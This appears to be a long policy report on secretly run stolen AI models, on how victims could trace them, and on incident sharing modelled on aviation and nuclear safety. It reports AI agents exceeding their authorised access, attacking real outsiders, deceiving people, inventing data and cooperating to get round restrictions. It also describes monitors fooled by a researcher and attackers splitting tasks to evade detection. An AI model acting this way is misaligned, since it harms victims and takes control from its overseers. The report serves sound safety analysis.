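The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider its policy of giving them open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents overstepped in other runs without that mistake. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

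So government testers can make the same sort of mistake as a company. But AISI's tests gave Mythos 5 opportunities that Anthropic's pre-release audits apparently had not, and they exposed behaviour that those audits had not predicted. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected parties, and published an account so that other evaluators could learn from it. It plans an independent review by METR. Cleared testers in a secret programme might have discovered the same behaviour, but warning GitHub could have exposed the programme.

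### Models that legitimate developers keep to themselves

Developers also run models that the public never sees, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, meaning that an AI system is available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems in-house, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. METR points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing just before release does little about theft and nothing about earlier misuse or misbehaviour inside the company.

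Internal deployment is the closest legal counterpart to a stolen model running in secret, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the nearest thing to an outside inspection of it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

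METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. However, it expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete the work or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

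The assessment documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder, including some that the companies already knew about and had privately reported to METR. For those incidents, METR's contribution was to compile them across the four competitors, which none of the companies could have done with its own records alone.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher had an insider's access but had not built the system. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

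The companies had considerable control over the main assessment. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could remove private information from the published account. METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to its conclusions. But the companies could not veto the report, and METR regards this as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

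### The case for outside audits, and two replies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to make such inspections routine. They argue that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Publishing more information would not close the gap, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and interpreting them takes expertise. Relying on companies to check themselves is not safe either, given the poor record of self-checking in other industries.

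One proposal would give independent auditors secure access to model internals, training processes, computing records and staff. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would offer one of four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

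The evidence supports the objection that insiders know the system better. The winners of the auditing game had training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both avoided close comparisons of their models, partly because each knew its own much better. But the proposal would give outsiders much of what insiders have. Familiarity also has drawbacks. OpenAI's staff knew their systems far better than METR did, and still missed what the agents' message board meant.

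A second reply is that cleared government testers could do the work without exposing secrets. Stix and colleagues themselves recommend that companies share information about internal systems with cleared staff and relevant government agencies, and METR concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives the model some protection. Brundage and colleagues object that governments alone may lack the expertise, capacity and speed. The problem is more basic if a state stole the model, because the testers it cleared would answer to the same government that wanted the model used.

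### What money can and cannot replace

A rich secret operator could reproduce much of outside testers' technical work. It could hire people as good as those who broke Anthropic's newer filters, and have one of them attack its monitoring software as METR's researcher did. Its testers would have the full weights, which Anthropic's testers did not have when they examined OpenAI's models. They could also work for months, while METR had six days on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face intrusion.

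The operator would find it harder to recruit testers who think independently. Testers who have passed the same vetting and work for the same employer are likely to try similar things, so 100 of them may find fewer faults than 100 strangers. They also cannot publish, so nobody outside can catch their mistakes the way critics caught those in Cohere's first account.

Ordinary users are the hardest to replace. Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the OpenAI models had already been in use for some time, which made major surprises less likely. Their simulated conversations did reveal a fault that users might meet, in which several models at first urged a deluded person to seek help but began to encourage the delusion over many exchanges. An operator could generate millions of such conversations, but someone would still have to choose the situations to simulate.

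AuditBench gives an idea of how much the choice of test scenarios matters. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated tester, had held using 106 prepared scenarios. The agent did slightly worse overall with these summaries than with plain conversation, scoring 30.9 per cent against 35.5. It recognised undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Most of the scenarios involved chances for dramatic sabotage, so they were a poor guide to other kinds of fault. An operator that uses its copy for only one kind of work needs less varied tests than a public chatbot does, provided the model's behaviour stays within that work. It may not, since Mythos 5 began inventing people when its only task was a hacking exercise.

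## What victims and investigators can tell about a hidden operator's model

A stolen model run in secret will probably still cause some accidents even if its operator tests it thoroughly, and outsiders will have to investigate without the operator's help. Victims have logs from their own machines. A company that sells access to a model has records of how its customers use it, but not of what a thief does with a copy. Researchers have found ways to recognise a model by its behaviour, and satellites photograph the buildings that house large numbers of AI chips.

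### What Anthropic saw and the victims could not

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The company made this attribution with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations and the authorities.

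Anthropic could do this because the attackers' traffic passed through its servers. The operators had told Claude they were testing defences for security firms, and had split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked until their sustained activity triggered detection. At its peak the group sent several requests a second, faster than any person could work. Claude took in far more data than it wrote, and Anthropic concluded that it was sorting stolen information without explaining it to a human reader. From patterns like these, the company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes approving the attack.

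A victim would have seen much less. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that human hackers also use, so the tools would not have pointed to AI, let alone Claude. The speed might have suggested automation, but ordinary scanning software is fast too. No victim could see the other targets. Anthropic's report does not mention any victim raising the alarm.

If the group had run a stolen copy of Claude on its own servers, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban, no unusual traffic to notice, and no records that anyone could have used to warn the 30 targets.

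The report contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own logs, so outsiders cannot easily check the attribution to China. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude, so the attackers may have used other models without its knowledge.

### A hacker whose agent exposed the evidence

In July 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker who used an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to search for vulnerable systems and try to break into them. Unit 42 could identify the model only because the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which accidentally made session logs, configuration files and lists of targets public.

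The hacker had also tried Western models. Unit 42 recovered no conversations with OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, from the exposed machine, but OpenAI had its own records. Its systems had refused forbidden requests, then flagged and disabled an account that OpenAI believes the hacker used, before Unit 42 contacted the company. Such records are useful to outsiders only if the provider checks them and shares what it finds. DeepSeek presumably had records as well, since the hacker used its official service, but Unit 42 does not mention any help from the company.

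The agent's attacks all failed, at least in the records Unit 42 recovered. The confirmed damage, including data stolen from three organisations, came from attacks the hacker ran by hand. An investigator who knew only that the hacker used an AI agent could easily have blamed the agent for these thefts.

A secret operator's agent could make a similar mistake, and Unit 42 argues that autonomous agents create new risks of exposure for the people who use them. But investigators cannot count on such mistakes, and identifying the attacker would not necessarily identify the model. Unit 42 linked the hacker to the city of Zhuhai through public GitHub activity, and outsiders attributed Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, to governments that had not admitted using it.

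### Recognising a model from an attack

Hugging Face's logs did not show which model was behind the July intrusion. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to make an attacking agent leave better evidence. They built honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers, and required visitors to supply something revealing before they could get what the decoy offered. One decoy appeared to hold passwords for electricity substations. Visitors had to name the model they were using and write a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note.

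Agents often answered truthfully, but in tests with 15 models, 7,854 of the 16,925 names they sent were not their own. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacking agent's claim to be Claude is therefore poor evidence that someone has stolen Claude. The researchers did better by ignoring names that agents often claim falsely and taking the first plausible name left, which was correct in 89 per cent of runs.

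When no usable name remained, the researchers compared writing styles. Their program breaks an agent's text into runs of two to five characters, gives rare runs more weight, and averages the results into a fingerprint f. For each known model, it stores a template T, the average fingerprint from earlier simulated attacks. It subtracts the overall average μ from f and each T, then picks the model with the highest cosine similarity, cos(f − μ, T − μ), which measures how closely the two vectors align.

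The name a model gave and its writing style together identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs on two decoys. Writing style alone identified it in 36 to 54 per cent, depending on the decoy and on whether the program had seen the same task or surrounding software before. Random guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. In a smaller experiment, the researchers told six models to give a false name, and identification by name fell from 95 to 8 per cent. Writing style still identified the right model in 77 per cent of runs. The 77 per cent figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the templates came from attacks that covered all the models and tasks in the experiment.

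Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that was more accurate under easier conditions. It identified the model family from shell commands in 98 per cent of sessions, but it chose among only seven models in a single attack scenario.

All these methods identify only the type of model, so a match would look the same whether the attacker had stolen the weights or was paying for an account. If the developer sells the model only as an online service, it could help tell the two apart by searching its records for the text the agent left on the decoy. If its servers never produced that text, somebody probably ran a copy elsewhere.

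Pasquini and colleagues did not test this combination, and it could fail in several ways. The developer's records might be incomplete, particularly for customers who reach the model through a cloud company. The fingerprint might be wrong, as it was in about one run in ten, or it might have matched a distilled imitation. The program also has no template for a model stolen before release. As published, the writing-style method always returns the nearest known model, so it would misidentify the stolen one. The developer could avoid this by making a template from its own unreleased model, but it would first need a reason to suspect theft.

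The attacker also has to interact with a decoy. A small deployment of decoys on the internet has already recorded real agents, including one running on DeepSeek-V4.1, a model the researchers had not used in their tests. An intelligence service that chooses a few targets carefully is less likely to come across a decoy than a criminal who scans the whole internet.

### Tests that question the suspect model

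Most provenance research deals with a different case, in which a company offers a model to the public and a rival suspects that it descends from the rival's own. The rival can then question the suspect model as a customer would. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same T random prompts and count how often they agree on the next fragment of text. If f is the suspected parent and g the suspect, the agreement rate is

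μ = (1/T) × (number of prompts x for which f(x) = g(x)).

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the test measures how often the suspect agrees with several unrelated models too. It reports a family connection only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with its suspected parent than with any of these. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the connections it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. The test relies on the suspect's operator not trying to defeat it.

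Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used a more varied collection of models, including merged and distilled ones. Their method swaps a few words in a prompt and measures how far the answer shifts, using 200 queries per model. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it identified 36.6 per cent of the true descendants, compared with 32.9 per cent for the best older query-only method they tried.

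False alarms become a serious problem when investigators have many models to test. If they tested 1,000 models and ten descended from a stolen one, at these rates they would flag about four of the ten, along with about ten unrelated models. The largest models in Shao and colleagues' collection had only 14 billion weights, far fewer than the biggest commercial systems, so the error rates may not carry over to those systems.

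Investigators can learn more about the model when they have better access to the suspect agent. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that gives an agent strings it is likely to mishandle when it calls a tool, then tracks how it repairs the mistakes. The method identified the underlying model with 96 per cent accuracy, even when the agent had a false identity. It could also separate two sizes of Llama 3 that break text into the same fragments. The method works only if the tester can give the agent a task.

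Outsiders cannot query a covert operator's model, so these tests would mostly catch a thief who put the stolen model into a public product, such as a company selling a service based on a competitor's stolen weights. An intelligence service using the model for its own work would not face such a test.

Investigators who obtained the weights, for example by seizing a server, could do far better. They could compare an unaltered copy with the original number by number. For altered copies, *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues, which summarise the tables of weights. In a test on 65 models of up to 14 billion weights, it caught 97.9 per cent of related models at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. It missed one model that had absorbed only a small part of another. REEF, an older method that also needs to see inside the model, scored 62.7 per cent in this study and 63.4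 per cent in Shao and colleagues' test, which suggests that the two studies' results are roughly comparable. Investigators can use such methods only after they have found the operator's machine or somebody has smuggled out a copy.

### What computing sites give away

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Their chips need massive cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's researchers estimate a site's power use by counting its cooling units and fans. They also read building permits and sometimes use drone video. At Meta's Eagle Mountain site, blurred fans and parked cars were strong evidence that two buildings were in operation. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* puts the site's computing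 power at 133 megawatts, enough for the equivalent of 151,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Those figures imply about 0.9 kilowatts per chip. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them, drawing about 11 kilowatts, roughly the average use of nine American homes. A thousand copies would need at least 11 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power at Eagle Mountain. These are minimum figures, because real systems need extra memory for the text they are working on. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch AI concentrates on the gigawatt scale, and a secret programme could stay far below that. Training a new frontier model from scratch would be much harder to overlook, but a thief doesn't need to do so.

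Even when investigators can see a site, images of it do not show which model is running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says it may be unclear who owns the chips and who uses them. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image that shows where a 700-megawatt site gives off heat. The heat shows that machines are in use, but not whether they are mining cryptocurrency or running an AI model.

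### Which accidents outsiders could trace

Outsiders are more likely to notice a break-in than to identify the model behind it, but they may miss the break-in too. After its own models' intrusions in 2026, Anthropic reached two victims, and neither had noticed anything. A victim with good logs may recognise an autonomous agent from the pace and pattern of its actions, as Hugging Face did. Identifying the model would probably require a decoy or a mistake by the operator, and showing that the copy was stolen would require the developer's records or the weights themselves.

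A partial identification could still improve safety. If a developer learned that an agent resembling its model had attacked a hospital, it could test the original model for the same behaviour and protect its customers without proving theft. This depends on the victim sharing its logs, and it would work less well if the copy had been heavily altered.

If the operator used the model to write propaganda or deceive people online, anybody could collect the text. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that told five AI vendors apart by their models' answers with 97 per cent accuracy. But paying customers can produce the same kind of text, so a match would point to a vendor but would not show whether the writer had an account or a stolen copy.

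Errors in the operator's own decisions would be much harder to trace to the model. Suppose an intelligence service used a stolen model to translate intercepted messages, and a mistranslation led the police to arrest the wrong person. A lawyer might establish that the intelligence was wrong, but the lawyer and the family would probably blame a human analyst. They would have no text or network log that could link the error to a model.

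## Sharing accidents and near misses between operators

Outsiders can rarely trace an accident that an operator keeps to itself, so it matters a lot what operators tell one another. US civil aviation has had a system for sharing such information for fifty years, set up in response to a crash.

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 was descending through bad weather towards Dulles airport, near Washington. The controller cleared the crew for a "VOR/DME approach", a landing guided by radio beacons, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 727-231*. The crew went down to 1,800 feet, an altitude that applied only closer to the airport, and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board, in *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974*, attributed the crew's decision to descend that far to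 unclear air traffic control procedures, which pilots and controllers had understood differently.

Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The pilots told United, which warned its own crews. According to NASA (2021), no mechanism existed for passing the warning to other airlines. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that Linda Connell, who later ran the reporting system, said United had also told the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information".

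### How the aviation system works

The FAA tried to collect reports itself in 1975 and received none in six months. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA, the pilots' union argued that the reports could not go to the FAA and proposed NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, insisted on strong immunity for people who sent confidential reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

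NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians and drone crews among those who send reports, and NASA (2008) adds government and military pilots. They can report a hazard or a near miss, which is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

In return, the FAA offers limited immunity. It may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot did not break it deliberately, has no other recent violation and reported to NASA within ten days. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA's staff remove the names of people and companies. They usually also remove airport identifiers, and they destroy the original reports, according to General Aviation News (2019).

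When a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, but it cannot order a repair. One issue of NASA's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, mentions alerts about a failed autopilot gyroscope in a Boeing 747 and confusing taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport. In the 18 months to June 2016, NASA sent 59 alert bulletins and 105 less urgent notices, according to NASA (2016). Reports also go into a database that anyone can search.

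By 2017 the Aviation Safety Reporting System had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, or about one alert for every 234 reports (NASA, 2017). The reports can't be used to calculate accident rates, because people choose whether to report, and a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to do so than one who doesn't. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article for the industry, cautions against the common practice of treating the reports as a statistically valid sample.

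### Evidence that operators learn from each other

The nuclear industry also failed to pass on a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators made things worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to send new instructions to its other customers. It had not done so by March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at another of its reactors, Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

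American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which circulates operating experience among its members, inspects their plants, accredits training and helps with recurring faults. Every utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) tested whether safety improved afterwards by measuring how the risk of an unplanned shutdown changed at 47 plants that were already running before 1976. They followed the plants until 1991, covering 5,349 operating spells, the periods between one shutdown and the next. More than 70 per cent of unplanned shutdowns began with a scram, a rapid insertion of the control rods that puts heavy stress on equipment.

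Their model gives the risk that spell i, at plant k in period j, ends in an unplanned shutdown after t days as

h(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(α_kj + x_i β).

Here λ₀(t) is the baseline risk after t days of running, α_kj is a level for each plant in each period, and x_i β adjusts for the time since refuelling, the length of the previous shutdown and whether the plant was in its first year. The adjustment matters because a reactor is generally more likely to trip after a long repair than after a short pause. Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–1985 and 49 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 44 to 54) in 1986–1991. No plant got significantly worse.

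The timing makes it more likely that the reforms helped. Plants normally improve fastest when they are young, but these improved faster in their second decade. Of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. David and colleagues doubt that the worst plants had just been unlucky, because the best ones did not get correspondingly worse.

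But every plant went through the same reforms at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) increased its inspections, demanded more detailed reports and kept some plants shut for years, while the number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 to 71. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the 49 per cent came from sharing experience. A record without trouble is also weak evidence of safety. In the study's data, Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 had the lowest shutdown risk of all 47 plants before the accident, yet it had the same valve flaw as Unit 2. A secret model that has run for a year without trouble might also have a flaw its operator hasn't found.

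Research on other industries gives some support for sharing. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002), a study of American airlines between 1983 and 1997, found that airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. The benefit was clearest for specialist carriers. This supports sharing because a single operator sees a narrower range of failures than a whole industry, but the study does not directly test a reporting scheme. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes and forgot the lessons more slowly. Failed launches are hard to hide, though, so the study does not show how well organisations learn from failures that a competitor describes in confidence. Both studies are observational, and the organisations that learned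 most may simply have been better run.

### A worked example

Suppose a particular failure happens on average once in ten operator-years. If operators fail independently and at a constant rate, the chance that at least one of n operators sees the failure within a year is 1 − e^(−n/10). A lone operator has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and ten operators who share every case have a 63 per cent chance. If the ten report only half their cases, someone reading the reports has a 39 per cent chance of learning about the failure that year.

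| Situation | Chance of learning of the failure within a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, alone | 10% | 10 years |
| Ten operators, all cases shared | 63% | 1 year |
| Ten operators, half the cases shared | 39% | 2 years |
| Nine open operators, when a tenth is secret | 59% | 1.1 years |
| The secret tenth operator, reading the nine | 63% | 1 year |

If one of the ten operators keeps quiet, the figure for the other nine falls by only four percentage points, and the quiet operator loses nothing. If five kept quiet, the figure for the other five would fall to 39 per cent.

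Several of the assumptions make sharing look more useful than it is. Sharing helps only if the operators run models with the same fault and use them in similar ways. They also have to recognise the failure, and a reader has to act on the report, which the FAA did not do in 1974. Failures may also happen close together, and a report gives little warning if it arrives in the same month as the reader's own accident. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all had agents act against real outsiders during tests between April and July 2026, probably because several models reached similar abilities at about the same time.

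Near misses help a lone operator considerably. If they were ten times as common as the failure itself, the operator would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a year. It would still have to notice the near miss, and Anthropic kept records of its April break-ins for about three months without noticing them.

### Voluntary AI networks in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main information-sharing network among the leading AI developers. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. All six have signed an agreement to share information voluntarily, which the Forum made public in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain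 unauthorised access to a model, and worrying capabilities. An accident might come under the last category, which includes models acting autonomously, but the agreement has no separate category for accidents or near misses.

Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, and the Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it. The update gives no numbers and no example of a fault that one company fixed because another had reported it. OpenAI's staff first saw their agents' message board in May 2026, and Anthropic has said that it searched its own logs because of OpenAI's public admission in July. Both companies had belonged to the agreement for over a year, but the private channel seems not to have prompted that search. Perhaps OpenAI never sent the early signs through the Forum, or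 perhaps Anthropic received something and did not act on it.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread warnings about AI security threats among critical industries. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes another proposal, which would count the AI industry itself as critical and put the US cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of protecting it.

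In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where AI developers and essential services can share the software flaws that AI systems find and avoid duplicating each other's work (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it. Participation is voluntary, and companies still have to consider how the scheme handles liability and confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle would be a natural place to report the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory, but it has no obvious way to report that the agents were cooperating to get round their restrictions.

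*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. NIST is the US standards agency, and the NSA is both an intelligence service and a security adviser. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) explains that a control near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Developers can report both to the three agencies. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would probably have qualified.

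Hoefer's main example is a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Even a developer that wants to report an incident can do so only once it knows about it, and Anthropic didn't notice the false tip until late September. It told the police in early October.

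AI companies also lack the protection that made pilots willing to talk. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew and when could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next accident. Frontier Model Forum (2026) asks for clearer legal protections. One American law protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats, but it is due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On 12 November, a White House task force discussed reporting but did not announce a rule or any new protection.

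*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends trying out safe harbours for companies that report early, making near-miss reports mandatory, and making sure lessons reach the rest of the industry. Some developers already have a legal duty to report serious incidents, but GovAI notes that even the EU's rules do not require them to routinely share what they learn with competitors. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is planning a forum where organisations can exchange such lessons.

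### Why a secret operator cannot contribute

An operator running a stolen model could hardly join any of these networks under its own name. Confidential reporting like that used in aviation would not help much either. NASA receives nearly 8,000 reports a month from a large workforce, so a report without names could have come from almost anybody. Only a few organisations run frontier models, and a useful report about an agent has to describe the model, the task and the safeguards that failed. If none of the known developers had sent it, readers would wonder who had. The body collecting the reports would also see the sender's name before removing it, and an operator that had committed a crime to get its model could not expect immunity.

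A thief could sometimes report a fault without revealing the theft. If the developer sells the stolen model, the thief could pose as an ordinary customer, so long as the fault also appears in the commercial version. Intelligence services sometimes give up valuable secrets to improve general security. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows. But anyone can buy Windows, so the NSA revealed little by showing that it knew about the flaw. Reporting a fault in an unreleased model, or behaviour that the developer's filters always block, would come close to admitting the theft.

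### What a secret operator can still read

Anyone who steals a model can also read the incident reports its developer publishes. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour and adopted a framework for publishing more. An analyst in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the framework a step in the right direction, though internal and voluntary. In one case a model looking up earnings figures for a California county found an exposed access key, used it without permission, failed to get the figures and made some up. In another, a research model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work. OpenAI will now publish such cases even before it has fully fixed them, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. This warns other developers earlier, but also anyone holding a stolen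 copy of an OpenAI model, who could search its logs for the same behaviour.

The published cases are a small selection. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report summarized in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Many may be trivial or duplicates, but only the developer can look for patterns across all of its own incidents.

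Secret operators also miss the information that the networks don't make public. For safety tests on AI and biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) describes one tier of information for the public, one for trusted experts and one that stays private. The Forum also plans to share safety tools that it considers too sensitive to release. A thief is therefore likely to get the least help with its model's most dangerous abilities, unless it steals that material as well. A thief that can take a frontier model's weights might also be able to read the developer's correspondence with the Forum.

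### What the other operators lose

The worked example's loss of four percentage points is based on the assumption that the secret operator fails in the same ways as everybody else, which is unlikely. The secret operator runs the model without the developer's filters, and an intelligence service might use it for long hacking operations that no commercial developer would attempt. If a failure occurs only in those conditions, the open operators will not see it until they or their customers start doing similar work, perhaps years later.

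The developer of the stolen model has the most to lose. Its original has the same weights as the copy, and so the same fault, just as the approach to runway 12 was equally dangerous for United and TWA. Hoefer observes that people can dismiss one strange event as an edge case, but several start to reveal patterns. A developer with two odd cases in its logs might take them more seriously if it knew of a third.

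### Sharing among allied services

Intelligence services could set up their own network. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share a great deal of intelligence through Five Eyes. If five allied services ran the same model and told one another everything, each would have a 39 per cent chance of learning of the example's failure within a year, about four times its chance alone.

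The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best evidence that sharing within a closed group can work. It kept its evaluations of individual plants confidential, and the industry's safety record still improved. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspected every one of those plants, required its own reports and could shut down a plant it thought unsafe. Allied services that shared reports only among themselves would have no such regulator.

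Theft makes it harder for allied intelligence services to run a group for sharing accident reports. A service would have to tell its allies what it had stolen, which it could not do if it had stolen from an ally's company. Services usually share information on condition that the recipient passes nothing on without permission, so the developer and its customers would not learn of the problem. States can fail to share safety information even within their own borders, as Soviet officials did when they withheld reports of a reactor fault from the staff of similar plants.

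An American service would have an advantage over the others, because developers who follow the October practices send their reports to the NSA, among other agencies. The service could learn from the accidents they report without disclosing its own.

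## Secrecy and safety in American and British nuclear weapons programmes

An intelligence service that ran a stolen model would have to judge the safety of its own secret work, as the United States did with its nuclear weapons programme from the 1940s. Engineers, doctors and inspectors wrote candid reports for the officials in charge of that programme. The government has since released many of these reports, so historians can compare what insiders knew with what they did about it. However, the nuclear programme was more exposed to outside scrutiny than a stolen model would be, because the public knew it existed. Congress funded it, neighbours could see the plants, and campaigners knew whom to question.

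### The Goldsboro bombs

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each could have exploded with the force of several million tons of TNT. The crash was public knowledge, but the government classified its engineers' analysis of how close the bombs had come to exploding. According to KVPR (2013), a Californian radio station, the journalist Eric Schlosser gave the Guardian a 1969 memo by Parker Jones in September 2013. Jones supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American bombs.

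The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) summarises Jones's findings. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent detonation. Jones concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for aircraft carrying live weapons on patrol.

A second Sandia report, released in 2014, showed that both bombs had been on the "safe" setting. According to History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, the force of the crash completed mechanical steps that normally need a person. In the bomb that landed intact, the arming switch held, although it was highly vulnerable. According to Boing Boing (2014), the impact moved the other bomb's switch to "armed", and that bomb could have exploded if the shock had not also damaged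 the switch's contacts.

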